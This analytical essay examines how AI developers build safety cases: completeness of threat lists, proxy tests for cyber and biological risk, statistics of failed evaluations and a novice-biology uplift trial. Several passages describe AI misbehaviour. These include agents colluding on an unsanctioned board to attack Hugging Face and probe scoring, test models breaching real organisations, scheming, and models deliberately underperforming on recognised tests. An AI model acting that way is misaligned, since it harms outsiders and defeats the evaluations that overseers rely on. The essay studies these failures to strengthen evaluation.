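Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different threats, so about two are missing. Because the numbers are small, this estimate has a standard error of about two, and a true total of 29, with six threats missing, would not be surprising.

The method assumes that the first team is no more likely to find a threat that the second team found than one that the second team missed. Teams that think alike violate this assumption. Suppose there are 40 threats, but 15 of them depend on knowledge that neither team has, perhaps of how military laboratories work. Of the 25 threats within reach, the first team finds 80 per cent and the second finds 60 per cent. On average, they would list 20 and 15 threats, with 12 in common (25 × 0.8 × 0.6). The formula again gives 25, but this estimates only the number of threats that people like them can think of, and the teams have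 missed 17 threats instead of two.

The estimate is generally too low when the threats that one team finds easily are also easy for the other to find. It is too high if the teams divide the field between them, because that reduces the overlap. The teams also have to decide when two descriptions count as the same threat, and a looser rule produces more matches and a lower estimate. The method counts threats without measuring how serious they are, so the two missing threats might be trivial, or one might be worse than the other 24 combined.

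The method is better at revealing an incomplete list than at confirming a complete one, because its most likely fault is that the teams think alike. If two similar teams produce lists with little in common, they have probably missed many threats, but close agreement may result from their having had the same training.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has used capture–recapture on its list of threats. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it chose its priorities using commissioned research, subject experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It mentioned no comparison of independent lists and no estimate of how many threats it might have missed. Because of those conversations, the published lists of different companies also shouldn't be treated as independent samples. Nearly all of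 the lists include biological weapons, but companies that consult one another and read the same research are likely to agree.

### Searching for unexpected abilities

Developers can also have people explore a model without a particular threat in mind. If a varied group of skilled testers does this for a long time and finds no dangerous abilities beyond those already listed, the list is less likely to be missing a serious threat. This assumes that the testers try the kinds of things attackers would try and would recognise a dangerous ability if they saw one.

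*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI testing with computer security testing, observes that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict, whereas vulnerabilities in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a badly set access control. This is a good reason to search with the methods the paper recommends, such as randomised tests and changes to the conditions in which a model operates. But if abilities are hard to predict, it is also hard to know when to stop searching.

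Testing that turns up no dangerous surprises is only weak evidence that none exist. If testers run *n* independent sessions and find no such surprise, they can be 95 per cent confident that surprises occur in fewer than about 3/*n* of sessions. After 1,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.3 per cent. A released model might take part in a million sessions, and up to 3,000 of them could then produce a dangerous surprise. The calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use, which is optimistic when an attacker is looking for the cases that the testers missed.

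Experience supports this caution. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that red teaming had missed various faults in general-purpose models, and that some harms appear only once a system is in wide use. Apollo Research pointed out that users had found ways around the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of release, although the developers had presumably tested for this. This example concerns safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but in both cases a few testers with limited time must anticipate what a very large number of users will discover.

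Testers also tend to look in the same places. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope or standards, and that many testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Most testing is in English, and most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders. More of the same testing would not close these gaps. A developer would probably learn more by bringing in people with different backgrounds, or testing the model with the tools and connections it will have in use.

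### Whether the danger has a known limit

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who write for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, object more fundamentally that developers of advanced AI don't know the limits of the harm it could do. For most projects, people can estimate those limits in advance. A bridge may collapse and kill the people on it, but it can't kill a billion people. An AI system that thinks very differently from people, or surpasses them in unprecedented ways, may produce outcomes that nobody could have expected, so they argue that experts can't know whether their list of worrying scenarios is comprehensive.

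This would undermine the nuclear approach as well as the five arguments. A bounding analysis needs a worst credible outcome, which the NRC defines as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. AI experts disagree about whether human extinction is credible. If it is, the bound is so extreme that a developer could exclude the risk only by showing that it is extraordinarily unlikely.

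The best reply is that a developer needs an argument about only one model, for the period until its next assessment, rather than about the limits of AI in general. Suppose the new model is only slightly more capable than one that millions of people have used for a year without a catastrophe. Any unlisted threat that the old model was capable enough to pose has had some opportunity to appear. The new model could add a serious unlisted threat only through what it can do that the old one couldn't, and this is less likely if the two differ little on broad measures of ability. Anthropic relied on something like this reasoning in version 2.2 of its policy, which exempted models from further testing if they were not "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested.

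The reply is fairly strong for modest updates to weak models. It is weaker when a model is a large advance, when its predecessor was in use for only a few weeks, or when an attack would take so long to prepare that a year without one proves little. It also assumes that danger rises gradually with general ability. Collman and colleagues question this assumption. An OpenAI rule from 2023 required new tests after each doubling of effective compute, and they object that nobody knows whether a smaller increase could cross a dangerous threshold. They also cite the discovery that prompting models to reason step by step brought out abilities that people had thought the models lacked. A new way of using an existing model can therefore make it more dangerous even if the model itself has not changed.

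Collman and colleagues propose that companies publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including a figure for threats nobody has identified, along with the amount of risk they are willing to accept. They acknowledge that any such figure would be largely guesswork, but argue that a published guess can be criticized and revised. They are right in one respect, because a company that proceeds without giving a figure for unlisted threats is still treating them as acceptably small. But a guess can also make a weak argument look precise, so the figure would be useful mainly if the company explained how it arrived at the estimate and what evidence would change it.

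### Hazards that arise before release

Safety engineers have criticised both how AI developers search for threats and the lists that result. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but left out much of the method. Engineers in those industries start identifying hazards before they build a system and continue until they retire it. Much of the AI work focuses on the decision to release a finished model, and bases the case for safety on tests that reveal no dangerous behaviour at that point. Aircraft makers also test engines, but their case for safety rests largely on design decisions.

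Feakins and colleagues find no agreement in the field on which hazards a developer should identify, or who should decide. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes above a certain number of deaths or amount of damage. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee losses on that scale. An engineer would normally want to record the fault much earlier, while it was still easy to correct.

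They recommend practices such as keeping a hazard log, in which an organisation records each hazard and what it has done to reduce the risk. A named person or body has to decide whether to accept any remaining risk. They are doubtful about another possible check on omissions, the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues suggested, and report that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases.

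A longer search gives a developer more chances to notice a threat, and a log makes it harder to forget one, but neither proves that the list is complete. In the worked example in Feakins and colleagues' paper, the claim that a system will not lead to a catastrophe rests on controlling two identified hazards, help with weapons and a model that conceals its real aims. The example is only an illustration, since the paper presents these as two of many possible hazards. A real safety case with the same structure would still need an argument that its list of hazards was long enough.

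Incidents in summer 2026 support the point that models can be hazardous before release. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

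Whether the companies' lists included this threat, in which a developer's own agents attack an outside company during a test, depends on how specific an entry has to be. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity, and its document for complying with European rules covered loss of control, but its Preparedness Framework treated long-range autonomy only as a subject for research. The published categories therefore included the skill and a broad description of the danger, but not this specific threat. A threat model has to specify the actor, the route, the skill and the harm, and by that definition the threat was missing.

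Anthropic's list came no closer to covering a model that attacks a real organisation because its testers set up an exercise badly. Version 3.4 of its policy requires the company to assess sabotage by misaligned AI systems, but such a model may have no aim of its own beyond the exercise. No malicious person has to be involved either. This kind of event is closer to an industrial accident than to misuse or sabotage, so a list built around attackers and misaligned models can easily leave it out.

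The reported harm was far below the level that either company describes as catastrophic, so the incidents do not prove that the lists omitted a catastrophic threat. Nor do they suggest that hacking tests had failed to detect the skill. They do show that both companies exposed outsiders to danger while running tests meant to detect danger. Two companies with similar methods failed in similar ways within a few months, as one would expect if they shared a blind spot, so agreement between their lists would have given false reassurance in this case.

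The gap resembles a nuclear risk model that covers a reactor at full power but leaves out accidents during shutdown. A model under evaluation is also in a special mode of operation, because its testers may have removed its training to refuse, given it hacking tools and told it to attack something, all before anyone has decided it is safe to release. Collman and colleagues had criticised Anthropic's 2025 policy for having standards for deployment and security but none for training or development. They had identified the stage at which these breaches occurred, though they did not predict the breaches themselves.

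They also describe a distinction from the petroleum industry that fits this case well: a risk counts as unknown if the organisation did not expect it, even if someone knew about it. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn such risks into known ones, which either have a plan to reduce them or are formally accepted by a manager. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that would mean adding the testing process itself to the list of threats, then looking for other stages, such as training and internal use, in which a model can act on the outside world before its safety case is complete.

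## Choosing tests that cover each threat

To test whether a model could help an amateur attack the power grid, a developer has to choose skills that stand in for the threat, tasks that stand in for those skills, and a way of running the tasks, because it can't score the threat directly. A low score is evidence about the threat to the grid only if all three choices were sound.

### From threat to score

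In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through these replacements for cyberattacks. Their template is an outline argument that a developer could fill in to show that its model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They break this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. At each step they state the assumption behind it and its "defeaters", the reasons the claim might fail despite the evidence.

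They start with a risk model (their term for a threat model), which consists of an actor, a method of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer in this example has to show that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Goemans and colleagues suggest one set of exercises for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. In the first set, the solver might have to identify which file contains a vulnerability, and then which code in the file causes it. Scoring is simple because the solver either finds the answer or doesn't.

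Whether these exercises are valid proxies depends on the pass mark as well as the tasks. A score of 30 per cent means little unless the developer knows what non-experts and apprentices would score on the same exercises using only internet search. Ideally, both groups would take the test, though volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. If the groups don't take it, experts have to estimate their scores.

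The developer also has to choose whether the model works alone, works with a human who gives it hints, or answers questions from people doing the exercises themselves. A non-expert may get little out of a chat window, while someone with more technical skill could build an agent around the same model and get much more. A developer that only watched people chat with the model would miss what such an agent could do.

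The model might score below the apprentice level on the discovery exercises. The developer then reasons backwards from this poor result in one setting to conclude that the model can't do the exercises, and therefore can't give a non-expert an apprentice's ability to attack infrastructure.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several ways this could go wrong. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on, though outside reviewers could check for this. Adding up scores may hide skills that are more dangerous in combination. Governments keep some attack methods secret, and a developer can't write exercises for methods it doesn't know about.

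The template also leaves novel cyberattacks untested, because it derives exercises only from conventional ones. The developer instead has to watch for new attacks after release, revise its safety case and, in an emergency, take the model offline. Harm could come faster than the developer can respond, especially if the model's weights are public. Even a completed template would therefore show only that the model is incapable of known kinds of attack.

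The example no longer fits the strongest models, as OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity shows. The steps from threat to score still apply to other threats and to weaker models.

### Skills as a graph

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and many threats need more than two. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, represent the skills as a graph. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, but they think most dangerous-capability evaluations follow the same procedure, even if nobody spells it out:

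1. Draw a graph in which each node is a skill and the arrows show how skills depend on or influence one another.
2. Devise tasks that each measure one or several nodes.
3. Run the tasks and convert the results into a probability that the model can do each one.
4. Combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability as a whole.

A task that measures several nodes is closer to a real attack, but a failure doesn't reveal which skill was missing. For example, a model might fail an exercise because it can't find a flaw that it could exploit if someone pointed it out. An attacker who already knows of a flaw could still use this model. Testing each skill separately would reveal that, but not whether the model can combine the skills, so a developer needs both kinds of task. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, said in a talk, *The State and the Science of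 AI-Bio Evals*, that it aims to measure one specific capability with each evaluation.

Balesni and colleagues say low scores establish inability only if the graph includes every relevant skill. The tasks must cover every node, unless failure on the tested nodes reliably predicts failure on the others. The tasks must also be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Balesni and colleagues say evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities explicitly. That makes it hard for an outsider to see which skills went untested.

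A developer doesn't always need tasks for every node. How many it needs depends on how the route combines the skills.

### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose a route to harm requires skill A, skill B, and either C or D. If the model fails a test of C, that doesn't rule out the route, because an attacker could use D instead. The developer would have to show that the model lacks both C and D. But if the model lacks A, the route is ruled out regardless of its other skills, so a single test of A can be enough.

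Testing a model for one bottleneck capability can rule out a threat only if that capability is necessary and the attacker can't get it elsewhere. Experts can be wrong about what is necessary. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum technical report on industry practice, gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which it describes as an agreed bottleneck. A model that fails at this may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. The Forum also warns that testers typically examine one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for implementation.

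Different actors can get different resources elsewhere. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. An amateur and a state lack different resources, so a developer can't assume that a bottleneck for one is also a bottleneck for the other without checking.

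If a developer isn't sure which skill is the bottleneck, it can test more than one. Suppose the developer is 80 per cent sure that skill A is necessary and unavailable elsewhere, and independently 80 per cent sure of the same for skill B. If the model lacks both, there is a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that neither is a real obstacle.

Most people are neither certain to succeed at a step nor certain to fail, so probabilities are more realistic. Take an attack with three independent steps, at which an unaided person has a 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 chance of success. The chance of completing all three is:

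0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09

If a model raises the chance at the middle step to 0.8, the total becomes:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

The attack is now four times as likely to succeed. The model helps only with the second of the three steps, so a developer that tested only the first and last would see no change and might conclude that the model provides no uplift.

The calculation also shows that the middle step should be tested first. Perfect help with that step would multiply the overall chance by five, compared with two for the last step and only about 1.1 for the first. But even if the model is no use at the middle step, perfect help with the other two would raise the overall chance from 0.09 to 0.2. If that is too high, the developer has to test the last step as well.

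These figures are for one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at the middle step, an unaided person would succeed at it 49 per cent of the time and complete the attack about 22 per cent of the time. The model would then roughly double the overall chance, to 45 per cent, instead of quadrupling it.

The steps may not be independent either. People who pass the hard middle step unaided are probably more skilled than those who need the model, and the less skilled may fail at the next step. Suppose those who pass the middle step only with the model's help have a 0.2 chance of passing the last one. The chance of completing the whole sequence is then 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.2, instead of the 0.36 calculated for independent steps. Testing each step separately could miss this, so it is also worth having people attempt the whole sequence.

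### What each kind of test can rule out

The table below broadly follows the Frontier Model Forum's classification, but gives knowledge questions and uplift studies their own rows.

| Kind of test | What a failure can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model lacks certain facts or can't reason with them | Whether the attacker needs them, or could look them up |
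| Bottleneck assessment | The model can't remove a particular obstacle | Whether the obstacle is real, and whether another person or model could remove it |
| End-to-end simulation | The model isn't enough to complete this scenario, whichever step is hardest | Other scenarios, and any steps the testers left out for safety |
| Uplift study with people | People like the participants gained little from the model in the time allowed | More skilled or determined people, and effects too small for the study to detect |

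A simulation is useful when nobody knows which step is the bottleneck. If people can't complete a realistic sequence of steps with the model's help, the developer has evidence that the model doesn't help enough, without having to identify the step that stopped them. The organisers often supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. Failure despite this support is more reassuring, but participants who succeed might have failed without it, so their success is less alarming than it looks.

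Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't, either on one difficult step or on a whole scenario. They are the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people, but a badly designed one can miss the effect. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that readers may take a null result to mean "no risk" when the study could not have detected the risk. A study of novices also provides little evidence about whether the model helps people with some training.

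Cost limits the choice of tests. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks) costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study every year, but not for every new model.

SecureBio therefore suggests using the expensive studies to interpret the cheap tests. Researchers would record where study participants got stuck, then find or write benchmark questions about the same difficulties. If a new model correctly answers questions that the old one got wrong, it may also be better at helping people overcome those difficulties. Vaccine researchers similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Finding correlations between benchmark scores and how much a model helps people requires detailed records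 of how participants used the model, and a correlation found with one group may not hold for another.

Some studies fall between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used existing biology benchmarks to measure how novices perform with a model's help. This tests what people can get out of the model, but only on tasks done on a computer.

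For models well behind the most capable ones, comparison with an older model may be enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can establish that a new model's risk is acceptable by showing that it consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release. This conclusion depends on the earlier judgement being correct. If the new model has an ability that the older one lacked, such as operating a computer, that ability may need its own test, even if the new model's general scores are lower.

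### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Biological threats are particularly hard to test by proxy because much of the work is done in a laboratory and most of the tests are done on a screen. Meta's tests partly address this problem. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), experts identified laboratory work relevant to each phase of an attack, and the testers used this to design questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work. The questions are rightly based on a threat model, but all 300 are multiple choice.

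*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the biological tests of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found that the three most common sets differ greatly in how much they reveal about the risk.

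The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions that often resemble those in a science quiz. Its designers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, and Ho and Berg suspect that this is why it measures practical skill poorly. LAB-Bench covers general biology research, such as interpreting figures and checking laboratory protocols. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are about troubleshooting virology experiments, and its designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a web search. Ho and Berg consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three because it tests practical know-how relevant to the threat.

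Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on VCT questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent on the full test, 56.2 per cent on a test of general molecular biology and 64.7 per cent on one about high-concern human pathogens. On each test, it outscored every expert who had taken part. A developer can't use these tests to argue that a model this strong lacks expert knowledge, so any remaining inability argument has to depend on something the questions don't measure.

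Hands-on skill is the obvious candidate for a gap in test coverage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) argues that written benchmarks don't capture the physical skill needed to carry out a protocol. The difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out may be large. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a wet-lab trial in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed multi-stage work.

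Developers sometimes label their tests in ways that ignore this difference. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on the model of that name, lists "wet lab capabilities" as the capability tested by a set of open-ended questions about fixing protocols. Answering such questions well doesn't show that a model could teach anyone to do the lab work.

Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill. Expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles, and people can put some tacit knowledge into words. Ho and Berg take a similar view of laboratory access. Facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but many people already have access to one. A commenter on the forum post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* similarly called basic laboratory technique "a very thin line of defense" because so many people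 have learned it.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different actors in mind. An isolated novice has no laboratory training, so a lack of hands-on skill may well be the main obstacle. A trained biologist already has that skill and needs help closer to what the written tests measure. A developer can reasonably cite missing hands-on skill in its argument about novices, but it needs a different argument for trained biologists.

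Robots may also take over some of the hands-on work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology and software, and reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that had a robot join pieces of DNA. This was a single procedure, and the user would still need access to a robot, but it makes a lack of hands-on skill a less reliable barrier than it was.

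Better proxies are possible. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find an artificial mistake inserted into a published protocol, and Ho and Berg doubt that such mistakes resemble real ones. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) also uses written tasks, but takes them from changes that scientists made to published protocols when problems arose during actual experiments.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for precise threat models and realistic experiments with clear controls, and argues against requiring assessments that lack theoretical validity. SecureBio answers that waiting for stronger evidence has downsides too, and that benchmarks remain the best cheap and repeatable evidence available. Both positions are reasonable, because a weak proxy may be good enough for tracking progress from one model to the next but not for concluding that a model is safe.

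### Easy tests and hard tests

Many dangerous-capability tests set an easy task that uses a skill the dangerous work requires. Failing the task is evidence that the model can't do the dangerous work, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Passing shows only that the model has one of the necessary skills.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, written in 2024, follows this through a series of biology tests. Models had already matched PhD students on questions that a web search couldn't answer, but they did much worse than PhD researchers at finding errors in protocols. The post therefore treated them as unlikely to help terrorists much. If a later model passed that test too, a novice might still not know what to ask it or lack the skill to follow its advice. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench, which includes the protocol test,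 largely saturated, with the best models scoring close to the maximum.

A test has to measure a skill the attacker needs, and an easy test may not. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol. A model that can't find an artificial mistake in the protocol may therefore still be useful to that attacker. Ho and Berg also say that poor performance on the existing benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but this is true only of benchmarks that test a skill the attacker needs.

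Very hard tests have the opposite weakness. The post proposes a trial in which non-experts spend three months trying to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000 and a basic laboratory. If the AI group did much better, it would be hard to deny that the model was dangerous. If neither group succeeded, the model might still enable people with slightly more training to succeed. If both groups succeeded, the world would be in danger, but the model would not have added much to the danger.

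A developer needs easy tests to rule threats out and hard ones to show when a threat has become real. It also has to decide in advance what result would count. The post leaves open whether a success rate of 5 per cent in its trial would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 per cent. In an earlier study of written biology tasks, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 from expert judges as a sign of increased concern, but admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary.

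Without such a decision, a developer can introduce a harder test each time a model passes. When its new model fails that test, the developer can again report that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Each failure may be real, but failing rules out less as the tests approach the difficulty of the attack itself.

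## How much a failed test proves

When a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, either it lacks the skill or the test missed it. How much the failure should reassure a developer depends on how likely the skill seemed beforehand and on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that a model with the skill would pass.

### Updating on a failure

Suppose that before testing, a developer puts the chance that its model has the skill at 20 per cent. The test has a sensitivity of 0.7, and a model without the skill never passes. The model can then fail in two ways. It may have the skill and slip through, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or it may lack the skill, with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that a model which failed has the skill anyway:

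0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

The failed test cuts the developer's estimate from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the starting estimate.

| Chance of the skill before the test | After a failure, sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
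| 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 55% | 17% | 3.8% |

Failing the same test therefore proves less as models improve. If a developer thought last year's model was unlikely to have a skill, a failed test may have been enough to conclude that it didn't. The developer may think this year's model is more likely than not to have the skill, in which case the same result would leave a lot of doubt.

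How much doubt a developer can accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, where missing a dangerous model did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer needed stronger safeguards if the chance of danger was above 1 per cent. To get below that level, it would need a test with a sensitivity of about 0.96 if the chance was 20 per cent before the test, or 0.99 if it was 50 per cent.

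Few developers could say whether their tests are that sensitive. To measure sensitivity, they need a positive control, a run in which a solver known to have the skill takes the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) says that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their tests detect the skill in those models. Kaur argues that without that figure, nobody can judge how much a model's failure proves.

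Kaur also drops the assumption that models without the skill never pass. If 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones pass a test, safe models are nine times as likely to fail it as dangerous ones (0.9 against 0.1). If 85 per cent of safe models pass instead, they are only one and a half times as likely to fail (0.15 against 0.1). Failing a test this easy is strong evidence of safety only if dangerous models almost never fail it. If they fail once in a thousand times and safe models still fail 15 per cent of the time, safe models are 150 times as likely to fail.

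### No successes in thirty attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers usually let it try a task several times. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the model fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the upper limit is:

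*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 30 of 30 attempts, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for exploratory testing approximates the same formula. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this problem in medicine in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits them with stressing that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

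An attacker can try more than once, so even a success rate below the 9.5 per cent limit can give them a high chance of succeeding. Suppose the true success rate is 5 per cent. The model would fail all 30 of the tester's attempts about 21 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried 10 times would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^10), and one who tried 100 times would have a 99 per cent chance.

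If a tester sees no successes in *n* attempts, the true success rate could still be high enough to give an attacker with the same number of attempts a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 10 attempts is below 10 per cent, the tester would need about 285 failures in a row. This limitation matters most where attempts take little time or money and the attacker can tell at once whether one has worked, as is often true when breaking into a computer. It matters less in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks and the attacker may not be able to tell a good product from a useless one.

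For rarer successes, the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur studies how often models give harmful answers, but the same algebra applies to skills. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a certain rate or at half that rate, and a tester wants a run with no harmful answers to raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of 100. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, the tester needs 915 trials. At 0.1 per cent the tester needs 9,204, and at 0.01 per cent, 92,097. Kaur concludes that below some rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

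Thirty failed attempts at one task are also weaker evidence than they seem if the concern is a whole class of tasks. Suppose a model can always solve one in ten hacking exercises and can never solve the rest. If testers pick one exercise at random and run it 30 times, they have a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failures. If they pick 30 different exercises at random and run each once, the chance is about 4 per cent (0.9^30). The two designs are equally good if the model has the same small chance of solving each exercise. Repeating a single task makes most sense when the threat depends on one step, such as a bottleneck that every attacker has to get past.

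Many evaluations mix the two designs, with several attempts at each of several tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 25 attempts at each of 30 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 750 attempts are equivalent to about 220 independent trials. If every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is then roughly 1.4 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation, though a more exact method also raises the limit.

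Developers don't always report clearly what they counted. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, which reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

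Human red-teaming needs the same care. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

### When every test has the same fault

More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer runs two tests through the same harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and records its answers. The harness has a 20 per cent chance of being broken in a way that makes every model fail. If it works, each test has a sensitivity of 0.9.

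A single test then misses the skill with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A developer that treated the two tests as independent would multiply 0.28 by itself and conclude that both would miss the skill only 7.8 per cent of the time. But the tests share a harness, so they are either both broken or both sound. The true figure is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.208

The second test reduces the chance of a miss from 28 per cent to 20.8 per cent, but no number of further tests on this harness could bring it below 20 per cent. If the developer again began with a 20 per cent suspicion that the model had the skill, repeated failures could not lower that suspicion below about 4.8 per cent.

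Finding out whether the harness works is far more useful than repeating the test. If a positive control shows that it does, a single failed test reduces the suspicion to 2.4 per cent, and a second reduces it to about 0.25 per cent. A developer that has run one test should therefore usually check the harness for faults before running more tests of the same kind.

The arithmetic applies to anything the tests have in common, including a poor prompt or a mistaken idea of how the attack works. It also applies to a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. Kaur points out that if the model decides once to underperform and does so throughout, all the results depend on that decision, and combining them can't provide more information than the decision allows. A positive control gives less protection here, because the reference model may not have underperformed deliberately.

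Combining different kinds of evidence is a better defence against faulty tests. Written questions, a simulated attack and a trial with human participants are unlikely to share a software fault, although they may all rest on the same mistaken threat model.

Even then, the remaining doubts add up, as they did for the four links of the inability argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, one would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, assuming the parts were independent. They noted that the requirement might be lower if several different arguments supported the same claim.

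### A laboratory trial that found no significant difference

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory had a null result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

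The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that two more successes among those with the models would have put that group ahead.

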